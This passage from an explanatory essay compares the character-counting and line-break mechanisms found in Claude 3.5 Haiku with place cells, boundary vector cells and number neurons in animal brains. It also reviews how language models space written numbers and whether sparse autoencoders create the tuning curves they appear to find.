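v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has a length of one. The similarity between two of them depends only on the angle d between the two values:

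s(d) = (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

The middle column of the table gives this similarity for several angles.

| Angle between the two values | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with weaker high frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.29 |
| 90° | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| 120° | −0.20 | 0 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.04 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, the similarity reaches zero at 72°, falls to its lowest value of −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Higher frequencies would cancel these ripples, but the network has no dimensions left for them. Five dimensions allow only five perpendicular directions, such as those for 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, so the vector for any other angle has to overlap with several of these.

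Having few dimensions does not make negative similarities unavoidable. The right-hand column uses the same five dimensions, but gives the higher frequency less weight:

s(d) = (3 + 4 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 9

This equals (1 + 2 cos d)² / 9, so it is never negative. But the peak is broader. Values 72° apart now have a similarity of 0.29, which makes them harder to tell apart. A network that needs a sharp peak in few dimensions will get ringing as a side effect.

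Gurnee and colleagues made the same point with two models. The first started with points on a circle whose vectors resembled only those of their neighbours, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. When they kept only the five dimensions that best preserved these similarities, ringing appeared. The second simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, again with ringing. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, a shape that earlier studies had found in representations of colours, dates and years.

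These models show that packing a curve into few dimensions is enough to cause ringing. They don't prove that this is the cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a trend across its layers supports the explanation. As the peaks in similarity become sharper from layer 0 to layer 3, the ringing also becomes stronger.

### Packing and noise

Each place cell is a separate neuron with its own firing rate, so recording 689 cells gives 689 numbers. The ten count features, by contrast, share about six dimensions, so at most six of them could be mutually perpendicular. Adding more of one feature to the residual stream therefore tends to change the readings of its neighbours. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the features' directions overlap because they are fitted into a smaller space, and a model with unlimited dimensions might make them perpendicular.

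Ringing also has no direct counterpart in the firing rates of place cells. Firing rates can't be negative, so the cosine similarity between two lists of firing rates can't be either, unless a researcher subtracts an average first.

This seems very different from the noise-averaging account of population codes in brains, but Gurnee and colleagues also mention noise. They argue that a separate perpendicular direction for every count would not be "robust to estimation noise", and that neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise. A trained network has practically no intrinsic noise, so this noise must come from elsewhere, and it has at least two possible sources.

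One advantage of overlapping codes is that they limit the effect of errors in the model's estimate of the character count. Two lines can both have 42 characters but consist of different words, and the model might represent one as 40 and the other as 46. If every count had its own perpendicular direction, the vectors for 42 and 43 would have nothing in common, even though the counts differ by only one. With overlapping codes, the two vectors are almost the same, so a small error in the count has a small effect on later layers. The overlap does not make the estimate itself more accurate, because all ten features are computed from the same residual stream vector. If that vector represents 46, all ten features will have values that correspond to 46, and averaging them won't correct the error.

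The other source is interference from other information in the residual stream, such as grammar or topic, which can push the vector in directions unrelated to the count. A longer curve helps because neighbouring counts are further apart on it. If the noise is equal in every direction, the Fisher information is the squared speed at which the vector moves as the value changes, divided by the variance of the noise. With angles in radians, the squared speed is 2 in the example with five dimensions and equal weights, and 1 for a plain circle of vectors with the same length. The rippled curve therefore has twice the Fisher information, which would reduce the typical error by about 30%.

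A straight line does worse than either. Transformers rescale their vectors before each layer, so a vector's effect depends mostly on its direction, not its length. Points along a straight line can differ in direction by at most 180°, which leaves only about 1.2° per character for 150 counts. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason the model uses a curve in several dimensions.

The two accounts share some mathematics because both a brain and a network need to tell nearby values apart despite disturbances. But a brain can gain precision by adding cells with independent noise, while the model gains it by bending a curve within a fixed number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues do not say how much of the probes' 5-character error comes from poor estimates rather than interference, so it isn't clear how much the bending helps in practice.

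### Wider curves at higher counts

Count features that respond late in a line have wider tuning curves than those that respond near its start, so they are active over a larger range of character counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this dilation and point out that the brain's representation of number has the same property.

They compare these features to number neurons, which respond to how many items an animal sees. Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded such neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys. Each neuron fired most for one preferred number and less for numbers further away from it. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports that the tuning curves of different neurons overlapped, and overlapped more for larger numbers. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes similar neurons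 in humans and crows, with broader curves for larger numbers. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, a brain imaging study in people, found that tuning width increased with preferred number in every map and every participant.

This pattern fits Weber's law, which holds that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size:

ΔS / S = k

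For example, if k is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 items from 12, and 100 from 120. A logarithmic code would produce this pattern. If every neuron's tuning curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a natural logarithmic scale, a neuron with a preferred number of 10 covers roughly 8 to 12, while one with a preferred number of 100 covers roughly 82 to 122. The second curve is therefore ten times as wide on an ordinary scale.

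The count features widen too, but probably not this much. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening as slow but give no formula. They also fitted the count curve with sine and cosine waves, which treat all counts alike and so do not allow for widening. The waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of PCA components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of directions. If the widths grew in proportion to the count, this fit would probably be much worse.

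Not every number neuron has a peaked tuning curve, either. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* tested 57 neurons in part of the parietal cortex. The firing rates of 14 rose with the number of items and those of 17 fell, so these neurons had no preferred number. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* simulated noisy neurons that rise or fall with number, and tested whether the analysis Viswanathan and Nieder had used to identify number-tuned cells could misclassify them as tuned. The two kinds are easy to confuse when only the numbers 1 to 5 are used, as in this simulation. The ten count features are less ambiguous, because their curves extend over 150 values and most of them both rise and fall within that range.

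Place fields also vary in width. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* found that fields were larger further from the walls of a box, and that a field's width in a given direction was roughly proportional to its distance from the nearest wall in that direction. On a track with a wall at each end, the widest fields should therefore be in the middle, whereas the count features keep getting wider towards the highest counts.

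Uncertainty about position could explain both patterns. *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells* proposes that the size of a place field reflects how unsure the animal is of its location, so it predicts that fields are largest in the centre of a track, far from the landmarks at either end. In a line of text, the only fixed landmark for the character count is the previous line break. The model builds its estimate from the tokens after that break, so errors can accumulate along the line. If each token added an independent error of the same size, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. It would double between 25 and 100 characters, whereas under Weber's law it would quadruple. Measuring the tuning widths exactly could distinguish these two explanations.

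The model may also have had less training on high counts. Every line that reaches 100 characters has passed 10, but many lines end before 100. In the dataset that Gurnee and colleagues made, tokens near a count of 100 would be about 18% as common as tokens near 10, assuming an equal amount of text for each line width. Neuroscientists use a similar argument, called efficient coding, to explain Weber's law. A system with limited capacity does best if it represents common values more precisely than rare ones, and small numbers are more common than large ones.

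Widening can also appear without any such optimisation. *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers* reports that some units in an untrained network had preferred numbers when the network was shown sets of items, and that units preferring larger numbers had broader curves, as in the brain. So similar widths in a language model and a brain do not by themselves show that both arrived at the same solution for the same reason.

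### How language models space written numbers

Researchers have tested the logarithmic explanation more directly with written numbers. These experiments use numerals in the text, such as "47", rather than counts of characters in a line, so they are only indirect evidence about the count features. Gurnee and colleagues cite one of them as a parallel to the dilation they found.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that made them repeat a number, and used PCA to project the resulting activations onto a line. They then measured how the gaps between 10, 100, 1,000 and so on changed. Each gap would be ten times the one before if the spacing were linear, and equal to it (a ratio of 1) if the spacing were logarithmic. The ratios for six models were between 0.54 and 1.33, much closer to logarithmic than to linear.

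Larger numbers also have more digits and often more tokens, so the spacing could reflect the length of the written number. To check this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching length. In Llama 2, the letter strings were much less well ordered than the numbers, which suggests that length was not the explanation. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the letter strings were nearly as well ordered as the numbers and had almost the same ratio (0.53 compared with 0.54), so length could explain most of the spacing in that model. The ratio also depends on the method. It was higher in every model, and above 10 in one, when the researchers replaced PCA with a projection fitted to the numbers' true values.

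Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In two main models, Llama 3 and Mistral, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at all 16 of the later layers tested. The number of digits also affected the distances, but it accounted for only 8–15% of their variation, while the logarithm of the number accounted for 55–63%. Splitting numbers into several tokens did not explain the result. Word frequency did not explain it either, because nouns with matching frequencies did not show the same pattern.

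The link between this spacing and the models' behaviour was much weaker. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two quantities, as Weber's law predicts. Its estimated threshold was a difference of about 20%, within the human range, but the confidence interval was wide (4% to 36%). Mistral had the same logarithmic spacing, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

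Cacioli also changed the activations along the direction that best predicted the size of the number. In an early layer of Llama, this affected the model's answers about four times as much as a change in a random direction, but shifted them by only about three percentage points. In a later layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it had little more effect than a random change. The evidence that models use this spacing is therefore weaker than the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count.

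Cacioli favours efficient coding as the explanation. Among about six million whole numbers from web text, larger numbers were rarer, by roughly the amount that efficient coding requires for a logarithmic scale. But this is only a correlation, because the models all learned from text of this kind. To test the explanation, researchers could train models on text with a different distribution of numbers and see whether the spacing changes. For the count features, they could similarly train small models on text in which long lines are more common and check whether the tuning curves at high counts become narrower.

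## Line-end features described as boundary cells

The ten count features respond to a token's distance from the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to the number of characters left in the line, and compared them to boundary cells. Different features are active at different distances from the line's end, much as different boundary cells fire at different distances from a wall.

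The researchers also worked out most of the steps the model uses to predict a line break from the lengths of individual tokens. We can therefore compare the responses in the model and the brain, and also how each produces them.

### How the model counts characters

Each token enters the first layer as a fixed vector, its embedding, which contains information about the token's length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay roughly on a circle with an added ripple. The model then has to combine the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break into a character count. Gurnee and colleagues report that the outputs of attention heads affect this count about four times as much as the parts of the layers that process each token separately.

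In principle, one head could count the characters in a whole line. Suppose it gives 3% of its attention to each token since the line break and the rest to the line break itself. Each token contributes a vector in the same direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters, and the line break contributes nothing. The length of the head's output is then proportional to the total number of characters. This would work for at most 33 tokens, or about 150 characters at the average token length, because the head's attention must sum to 100%.

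The heads in Haiku are less exact. For the first few tokens of a line, each important first-layer head attends only to the line break. It then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that number by an average token length of about four characters, then adjusts the result for whether the tokens it attends to are long or short.

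One of these heads attends to the line break for about the first four tokens. The line then probably has no more than about 15 characters, and the head's output pushes the count towards 5 to 20 and away from 30 to 80. After that, the head's default estimate is about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. It shifts the count down towards 10 to 35 if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, and up if they have five or more. While its attention is divided, the output is a mixture of the two estimates.

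Other heads move their attention away from the line break at different points, so together they cover the line. Each first-layer head's average output lies almost along a straight line, and it takes the sum of several heads' outputs to form the curve that represents the count. Second-layer heads do something similar but also use the first layer's estimate, which makes the count more precise.

To test how much of the count these heads explain, Gurnee and colleagues predicted it from the heads' outputs alone. Five first-layer heads reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reached 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters. The probes that used the whole residual stream had an error of 5, so the eleven heads probably account for most of the count but not all.

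### Recounting and path integration

An animal that tracks its position by path integration keeps an estimate of where it is and updates it with each movement:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here xₜ is the position after step t and vₜ is the movement during that step. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested a similar mechanism, in which a movement signal could activate the cells for the next position in advance.

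The first-layer heads in Haiku estimate the character count in a different way:

cₜ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₜ

where ℓ₁ is the length of the first token after the line break and ℓₜ is the length of the current one. At the next token, the heads estimate the whole sum again from the earlier tokens. They can do this because a transformer keeps the vectors of all the tokens it has processed. A walking rat presumably has no comparable record of its steps.

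The two methods give the same answer when there are no errors. Suppose three tokens have 4, 6 and 5 characters, so the correct count is 15, and something raises the estimate by 3 after the second token. Path integration would carry the error forward and give 18, while a fresh estimate at the third token would still give 15. Errors can build up over a long line in Haiku too, because there are more token lengths to estimate incorrectly, but the first layer does not carry an incorrect total from one token to the next.

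Because of this difference, boundaries serve different purposes in animals and in Haiku. An animal that relies on path integration accumulates errors, and researchers think that walls and edges correct them (*Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields*). *Evidence for allocentric boundary and goal direction information*, a study of the human brain, likewise describes boundaries as an error-correction signal for path integration. Haiku counts from the previous line break at every token, and its features for the approaching end of the line do not correct the count.

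The second layer weakens the contrast slightly. Its heads can read the first layer's estimates, possibly including those for earlier tokens. Adding recent token lengths to an earlier estimate would resemble path integration. But the model can make such an update at most once per layer, whereas an animal can continue for thousands of steps.

An experimenter could measure how much of this updating happens by changing the count at one token and checking whether the count at the next token changes by the same amount. The intervention on the aluminum prompt does not measure this, because Gurnee and colleagues set the counts for "also" and "called" separately.

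### How the model detects the end of a line

A rat can see or touch a wall, but the model has to use the lines above to infer where the current line must end. Line-break tokens have their own features for the width of the line they end. The model seems to measure that width with a similar counting method, using partly different heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could, for example, use the longest, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

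The model stores the character count at the current token and the line width at an earlier line break. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two. The query from the current token contains the count, and the key from the line break contains the width.

In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width of the same size are only slightly similar, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices rotate the two curves so that they line up almost perfectly, with a maximum similarity close to 1, but with an offset. A count of i matches best with a width slightly larger than i, so the head attends most strongly to the line break shortly before the line is full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

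The circular code from the section on ringing shows why a rotation is useful here. If each character corresponds to a fixed angle a, and s is the similarity between two vectors as a function of the angle between them, then the match between a count i and a width k is

match(i, k) = s(a · (k − i − ε))

where ε is the head's offset in characters. The match depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining. It is the same for 42 characters on a 50-character line as for 112 characters on a 120-character line, so a single head can work for every line width.

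This comparison works on a rippled curve only if a linear operation can slide the whole curve along itself, moving each count to where a slightly higher count was. Gurnee and colleagues found this property, at least approximately, in Haiku's count curve and in codes built from sine and cosine waves. The curves from their simulation of points that attract and repel each other generally lack it, even though they show the same ringing. So packing many values into few dimensions can explain the ripples, but not why Haiku's curve is so well suited to the comparison.

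The comparison is also a reason to represent the count and the width in several dimensions. If each were a single number, comparing a query with a key would just multiply the two. A count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000, as would a count of 20 and a width of 100, although 10 characters remain in the first case and 80 in the second. In principle, a model could instead copy the width to the current token and subtract the count there, so the argument explains why Haiku's method needs several dimensions but not why Haiku uses that method.

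### Why one boundary head is not enough

Like a single neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve, a boundary head can produce the same output for two different distances. One head in Haiku produces much the same output with 5 characters remaining in the line as with 17. Confusing the two would be a serious error, since a nine-letter word fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

Haiku solves this with several boundary heads that have different offsets. Gurnee and colleagues examined three in the same layer. The first head's output changes most when between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20 characters remain, the second's when between 10 and 20 remain, and the third's when between 5 and 15 remain. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three forms a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along it. Those two dimensions account for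 92% of the variance in the vectors for characters remaining. Other layers contain further sets of about three boundary heads.

This is a population code in the sense of the earlier sections, and the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same two experiments on the number of characters remaining as they had on the character count. Removing the two dimensions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break, and substituting other values at the end of the aluminum prompt changed the probability of a line break.

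The ringing in the count curve also produces weak matches at the wrong distances, but these have little effect on these heads. A head converts its match scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so a score 5 below the highest gets less than 1% as much attention.

### How the model decides whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary features respond to the number of characters left in the line, regardless of the next word. Deciding whether to break the line also requires the length of that word. In the aluminum prompt, where 8 characters remain, "tin" would fit but "aluminum" doesn't.

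Features in later layers combine the two quantities. The most influential feature for the line break in the aluminum prompt is active when the next word would make the line too long. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that makes the model more likely to write "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

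To see how the model makes this comparison, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations near the end of the network for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a chart. If characters remaining are on the horizontal axis and the next token's length is on the vertical axis, all the tokens that are too long lie above the diagonal. A flat surface can therefore separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. (The paper prints the condition for a break as characters remaining minus token length being at least zero, which seems to be the wrong way round.)

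This surface predicts line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. Given one random token that is followed by a line break and one that isn't, it ranks the two correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the model's activations to three dimensions, and others occur when Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows.

The method seems to depend on the model's best guess for the next word. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long to fit, add it to the probability of a line break, and leave the other words unchanged. Haiku doesn't appear to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ a lot from its predictions for the same text without line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues also think the full mechanism must be more complicated than a flat surface, since many words consist of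 several tokens.

The model also uses the remaining space after it breaks a line. Another group of features records how many characters were left. If a line ended with 8 characters to spare, the next word should have at least 8 letters, because a shorter one would have fitted. Someone who looked only at examples where these features are active could easily label them "line break" and miss this use.

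### The boundary vector cell model

Researchers predicted boundary cells to explain why place fields tend to stay in corresponding spots when a box changes size or shape. O'Keefe and Burgess reported this pattern in 1996, after recording place cells in four rectangular boxes. Lever recalls that O'Keefe had wanted to find the point at which the cells would switch to an entirely new map, but most did not switch.

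Burgess explained the result with a simple model. A place cell adds up to four inputs, each of which peaks at a particular distance from one of the walls, and fires if the sum is above a threshold:

rate = max(0, g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ − T)

Each g is a Gaussian tuning curve over the distance from one wall, and T is the threshold. Suppose a cell has two inputs, one that peaks 10 cm from the west wall and one that peaks 10 cm from the south wall. Both have a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the threshold is 1.2. At a point 10 cm from both walls, the sum is 2 and the cell fires. At a point 10 cm from the west wall but 50 cm from the south wall, the second input is almost zero, so the sum is about 1 and the cell does not fire. If the box gets larger, the place field stays near the south-west corner.

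At first these inputs were only curves in an equation. Later versions of the model, including that of Hartley and colleagues in 2000, treated them as the responses of boundary vector cells, which nobody had yet observed. The model also predicted that some place cells should gain a second field when an experimenter puts a new barrier in the box. Lever found this during his doctorate in the late 1990s, several years before he recorded the boundary cells.

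In the current model, a boundary vector cell fires most when a boundary lies at a certain distance and compass direction from the animal, whichever way the animal is facing. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* compared the activity of 517 neurons in the subiculum of adult rats with idealised cells of this kind and classified 187 of the neurons as boundary vector cells. Most preferred short distances, but some fired up to half the width of the box from a wall.

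Haiku's line-end features resemble boundary vector cells more than border cells, which fire when the animal is very close to a boundary. Gurnee and colleagues describe cells that are active at specific distances from a boundary, which fits boundary vector cells, but they cite the 2008 paper that described border cells in the entorhinal cortex.

Place cells and boundary vector cells are harder to tell apart in a line of text than in a box. A line has one dimension and two ends, so "distance and direction to a boundary" can mean the distance from either end. The count features, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to place cells, respond at certain distances from the start of the line. By the definition above, they could also count as boundary vector cells, and we can't tell which name is better from the tuning curves alone.

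The responses differ more clearly in what they depend on. Lever and his colleagues found that boundary vector cells responded to the boundaries of new surroundings as soon as the rat encountered them. Haiku cannot detect the end of a line until it has earlier lines to measure, and in the experiments it predicted line breaks reliably only by the third line.

The closest match for this in the brain may be the vector trace cell, a type of boundary vector cell. When Lever's group put a wine bottle in the box, these cells gained a firing field at the expected distance and direction from it, and they kept that field after the bottle was removed. Haiku's line-end features also respond to a boundary that isn't there but that earlier experience suggests. The resemblance is limited, because the model works out the distance afresh from a count and a width, and nobody has shown that the cells do anything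 similar.

### Which comes first

In the boundary vector cell model, boundary signals produce the responses of place cells. The order is reversed in Haiku, where the features for the character count and the line width feed the boundary features, which feed the features that predict a line break.

The evidence for this order in Haiku is strong. Gurnee and colleagues traced which features influence which others in the aluminum prompt and found that the count features and the line-width features together activate the boundary features. The network's structure also rules out the opposite direction, because the count features appear in the model's first few layers and the boundary features appear about a third of the way through. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the text the model writes.

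The order in the brain is much less certain. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues write in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* that it is unknown how place cells, border cells and grid cells (which fire at many points in a regular triangular pattern) interact during navigation. They note that one prominent theory derives place cells from grid cells, but that place cells mature earlier in young rats and inactivating them has abolished grid cell activity. In their simulated network, place-like units received input mainly from boundary-tuned units. This fits the boundary vector cell model, but the researchers had fixed the direction of the connections in advance.

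The boundary vector cells that Lever found are in the subiculum, which receives input from CA1, the part of the hippocampus where he recorded place cells. On this route, the signal goes from place cells to boundary cells, as it does in Haiku. But CA1 also sends signals through the subiculum to the entorhinal cortex, which contains border cells and sends input back to the hippocampus. The brain's circuit is therefore a loop, in which each type of cell could influence the other.

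However, boundary cells in the subiculum don't seem to be a simple readout of place cells. Lever recorded both types at once while rats explored three very different environments. The place cells changed their firing patterns completely from one environment to the next, while some of the boundary cells kept the same preferred distance and direction. If a fixed combination of those place cells had determined the boundary cells' responses, those responses should have changed too.

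Studies of young rats provide some support for the original order. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* reports that border cells are present in the entorhinal cortex by 17 days after birth. Before grid cells emerge at around 21 days, place cells are more stable and accurate near walls than elsewhere. Boundary cells in the subiculum mature more slowly and are still less precise at 25 days than those of adults. So if boundary cells help create early place fields, the ones in the entorhinal cortex are better candidates. Still, the order in which cells mature doesn't show that one type drives the other.

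The reversal in Haiku is therefore a clear difference from the boundary vector cell model, but perhaps not from the brain. It means researchers can't use the names of the cells that Haiku's features resemble to infer how those features are connected.

### The "@@" illusion

An explanation of a mechanism should also predict when the mechanism will fail, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for failures by checking what else the counting heads do in a wider range of text. They found that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This happens in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. There, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

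They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before.

To test whether any meaningless pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Half of the strings repeated one character, as "@@" does, but the repetition made no clear difference. Most of the strings moderately affected the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely token. A few had a much larger effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these appear in code or separate pieces of text.

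The strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break also tended to affect the prediction more. This correlation supports the proposed explanation but doesn't establish it, because strings that look like code could also make the model less certain that the text is ordinary prose with a fixed line width. A more direct test would be to leave "@@" in the prompt but prevent these heads from attending to it. If the explanation is correct, the model should predict the line break again.

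Another experiment makes it less likely that "@@" just confuses the model about the type of document. The researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" into one of them changed its answer, regardless of the order of the options. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one. General confusion would not explain this, but it is what one would expect if the model measured the length from "@@" onwards.

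It isn't entirely clear which quantity the illusion changes in the aluminum prompt. Gurnee and colleagues describe a change in the estimated character count. But the heads they show attend from a line break, where the model stores the line width, so the insertion may instead distort its estimate of the line width.

The prediction came from studying the attention heads. They measure from an earlier token, so another token that attracts their attention should disrupt the measurement. The names "place cell" and "boundary cell" would not have led anyone to try "@@". At most, the barrier experiments in rats might suggest that inserting a new boundary would produce additional responses. They don't indicate which characters the model would treat as a boundary, and most of the 180 strings had no such strong effect. Knowing how the heads work had already led the researchers to predict correctly, after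 finding the first boundary head, that there must be others with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues call the effect a "visual illusion" and compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. They say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human perception, but they think both cases may involve applying a learned expectation in the wrong context. People may misjudge a line's length because they interpret it as part of a three-dimensional scene, and the model may misjudge the length of a line of text because it treats "@@" as it would in a git diff.

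## Does the tuning belong to the model or to the sparse autoencoder?

The count and line-end features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are directions that a crosscoder learned during its own training. That training favors using few features at a time, so some of the features' resemblance to place cells could come from the crosscoder rather than the model.

### Bell-shaped curves from a plain circle

Suppose a model represents an angle θ as a point on a circle in two dimensions, (cos θ, sin θ). This code contains nothing like a cell with a preferred angle. Now fit a sparse autoencoder to it. Its feature activations can't be negative, so it needs separate features for the two halves of each axis. Four features are enough, with these activations:

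max(0, cos θ), max(0, sin θ), max(0, −cos θ), max(0, −sin θ)

The four features rebuild the circle exactly. Each has a smooth tuning curve with a single peak, at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and is inactive over half the circle. At almost every angle, two features are active. A researcher who saw only the features could reasonably describe them as a small population of direction-tuned cells. But the features would rebuild the circle equally well if all four were rotated by 20°, so their preferred angles carry no information about the model.

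Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle. The features spread around the circle, and each was active on a shorter arc when there were more of them. This happened because the sparsity penalty in this experiment was proportional to the sum of the activations. If two neighbouring features rebuild each point exactly, their activations add up to 1.27 on average with four features, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. (A real encoder can only approximate these activations.) Narrower features therefore lower the penalty slightly, and Michaud and colleagues found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features on the circle. The circle stayed the same, so the width of the tuning curves depended only on the size of the dictionary.

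When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, which for a circle means the four features above. Points would vary this way if a model represented a value more strongly in some contexts than in others, and Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. The variation in distance would prevent endlessly fine tiling, but the tuning curves would still have peaks, because the four-feature solution has them too.

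### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a feature manifold. In capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the whole manifold, and the autoencoder uses the same group for every value. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, many features respond to each value, and nearby values activate heavily overlapping sets of features. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

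To tell the three apart, they look at which features are active together. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to a record of which features are on or off for each input. It estimates a coupling J for every pair of features. The coupling is positive if activity in one makes activity in the other more likely, given the state of all the remaining features, and negative if it makes it less likely. The average sign of the couplings in a group is then

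ρ = Σ sign(J) / number of pairs

where the sum runs over all pairs in the group.

| Regime | Number of features | Active for a given value | Average sign ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | The whole group | Close to +1 |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Close to −1 |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, with heavy overlap | Near zero |

Real dictionaries may not fit these regimes neatly. The four features on the plain circle span exactly its two dimensions, as in capture, but there are twice as many features as dimensions, and opposite features are never active together. Their tuning curves resemble those seen in tiling. So a peaked tuning curve isn't enough to tell which regime a feature belongs to.

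Bhalla and colleagues tested the scheme on data built from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled them all to the same typical size so that large ones wouldn't dominate training, and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The autoencoders had 512 features and kept only the k largest activations for each input, with k between 3 and 25.

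To score capture, the researchers selected about as many features for each manifold as it had dimensions, each time adding the feature whose direction explained the most remaining variance. They then measured how much of the manifold these features alone could rebuild. The score was highest when k, the number of active features, was about 4. Unrelated manifolds shared features and broke into pieces when k was lower, and many redundant features responded to each point when it was higher.

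A best value of 4 is surprisingly low. The manifolds in this test take up between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once should require about ten active features. The couplings separated most cleanly into one group per manifold when k was about 8 to 16, which fits that estimate better. Whatever the best value is, this one setting of the autoencoder determined whether it captured, shattered or diluted the manifolds, which were the same in every run.

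### Year and weekday features in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then studied an open language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They collected residual stream vectors after layer 19 for nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. Most of the prompts came from templates, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with the number varied. They trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of general text. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active features per token. The main analysis kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, 16 of the 25 listed.

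None of this produced compact capture. As the researchers allowed more features for a concept, the variance explained kept rising until there were many more features than dimensions. On average across concepts and autoencoders, this puts the features in the dilution regime. The standard is slightly strict, because a concept may need two non-negative features per dimension, as the circle does. However, Bhalla and colleagues say diluted groups often have about ten times as many features as dimensions, which a factor of two would not explain.

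The researchers plotted the tuning curves of each autoencoder's ten strongest year features over 199 years. Most autoencoders had some features that were active every ten years, such as in years ending in 7, and others that indicated the decade. This divides the range efficiently, because twenty decade features and ten digit features could together identify any of the 199 years. Unlike a typical place cell, though, each digit feature has more than one receptive field.

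But these features may be responding to how the year is written. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so it receives "1847" as "184" followed by "7". The first token gives the decade and the second gives the final digit, so the two kinds of feature match the two tokens. Testing the features on years written out in words would show whether they respond to the date or to its digits.

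Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature was strongest at each point in the space around the weekday manifold. All the autoencoders had features selective for particular days, but the shapes of the receptive fields depended on the type of autoencoder. Given the same model activations, one type divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, and another divided it with straight cuts.

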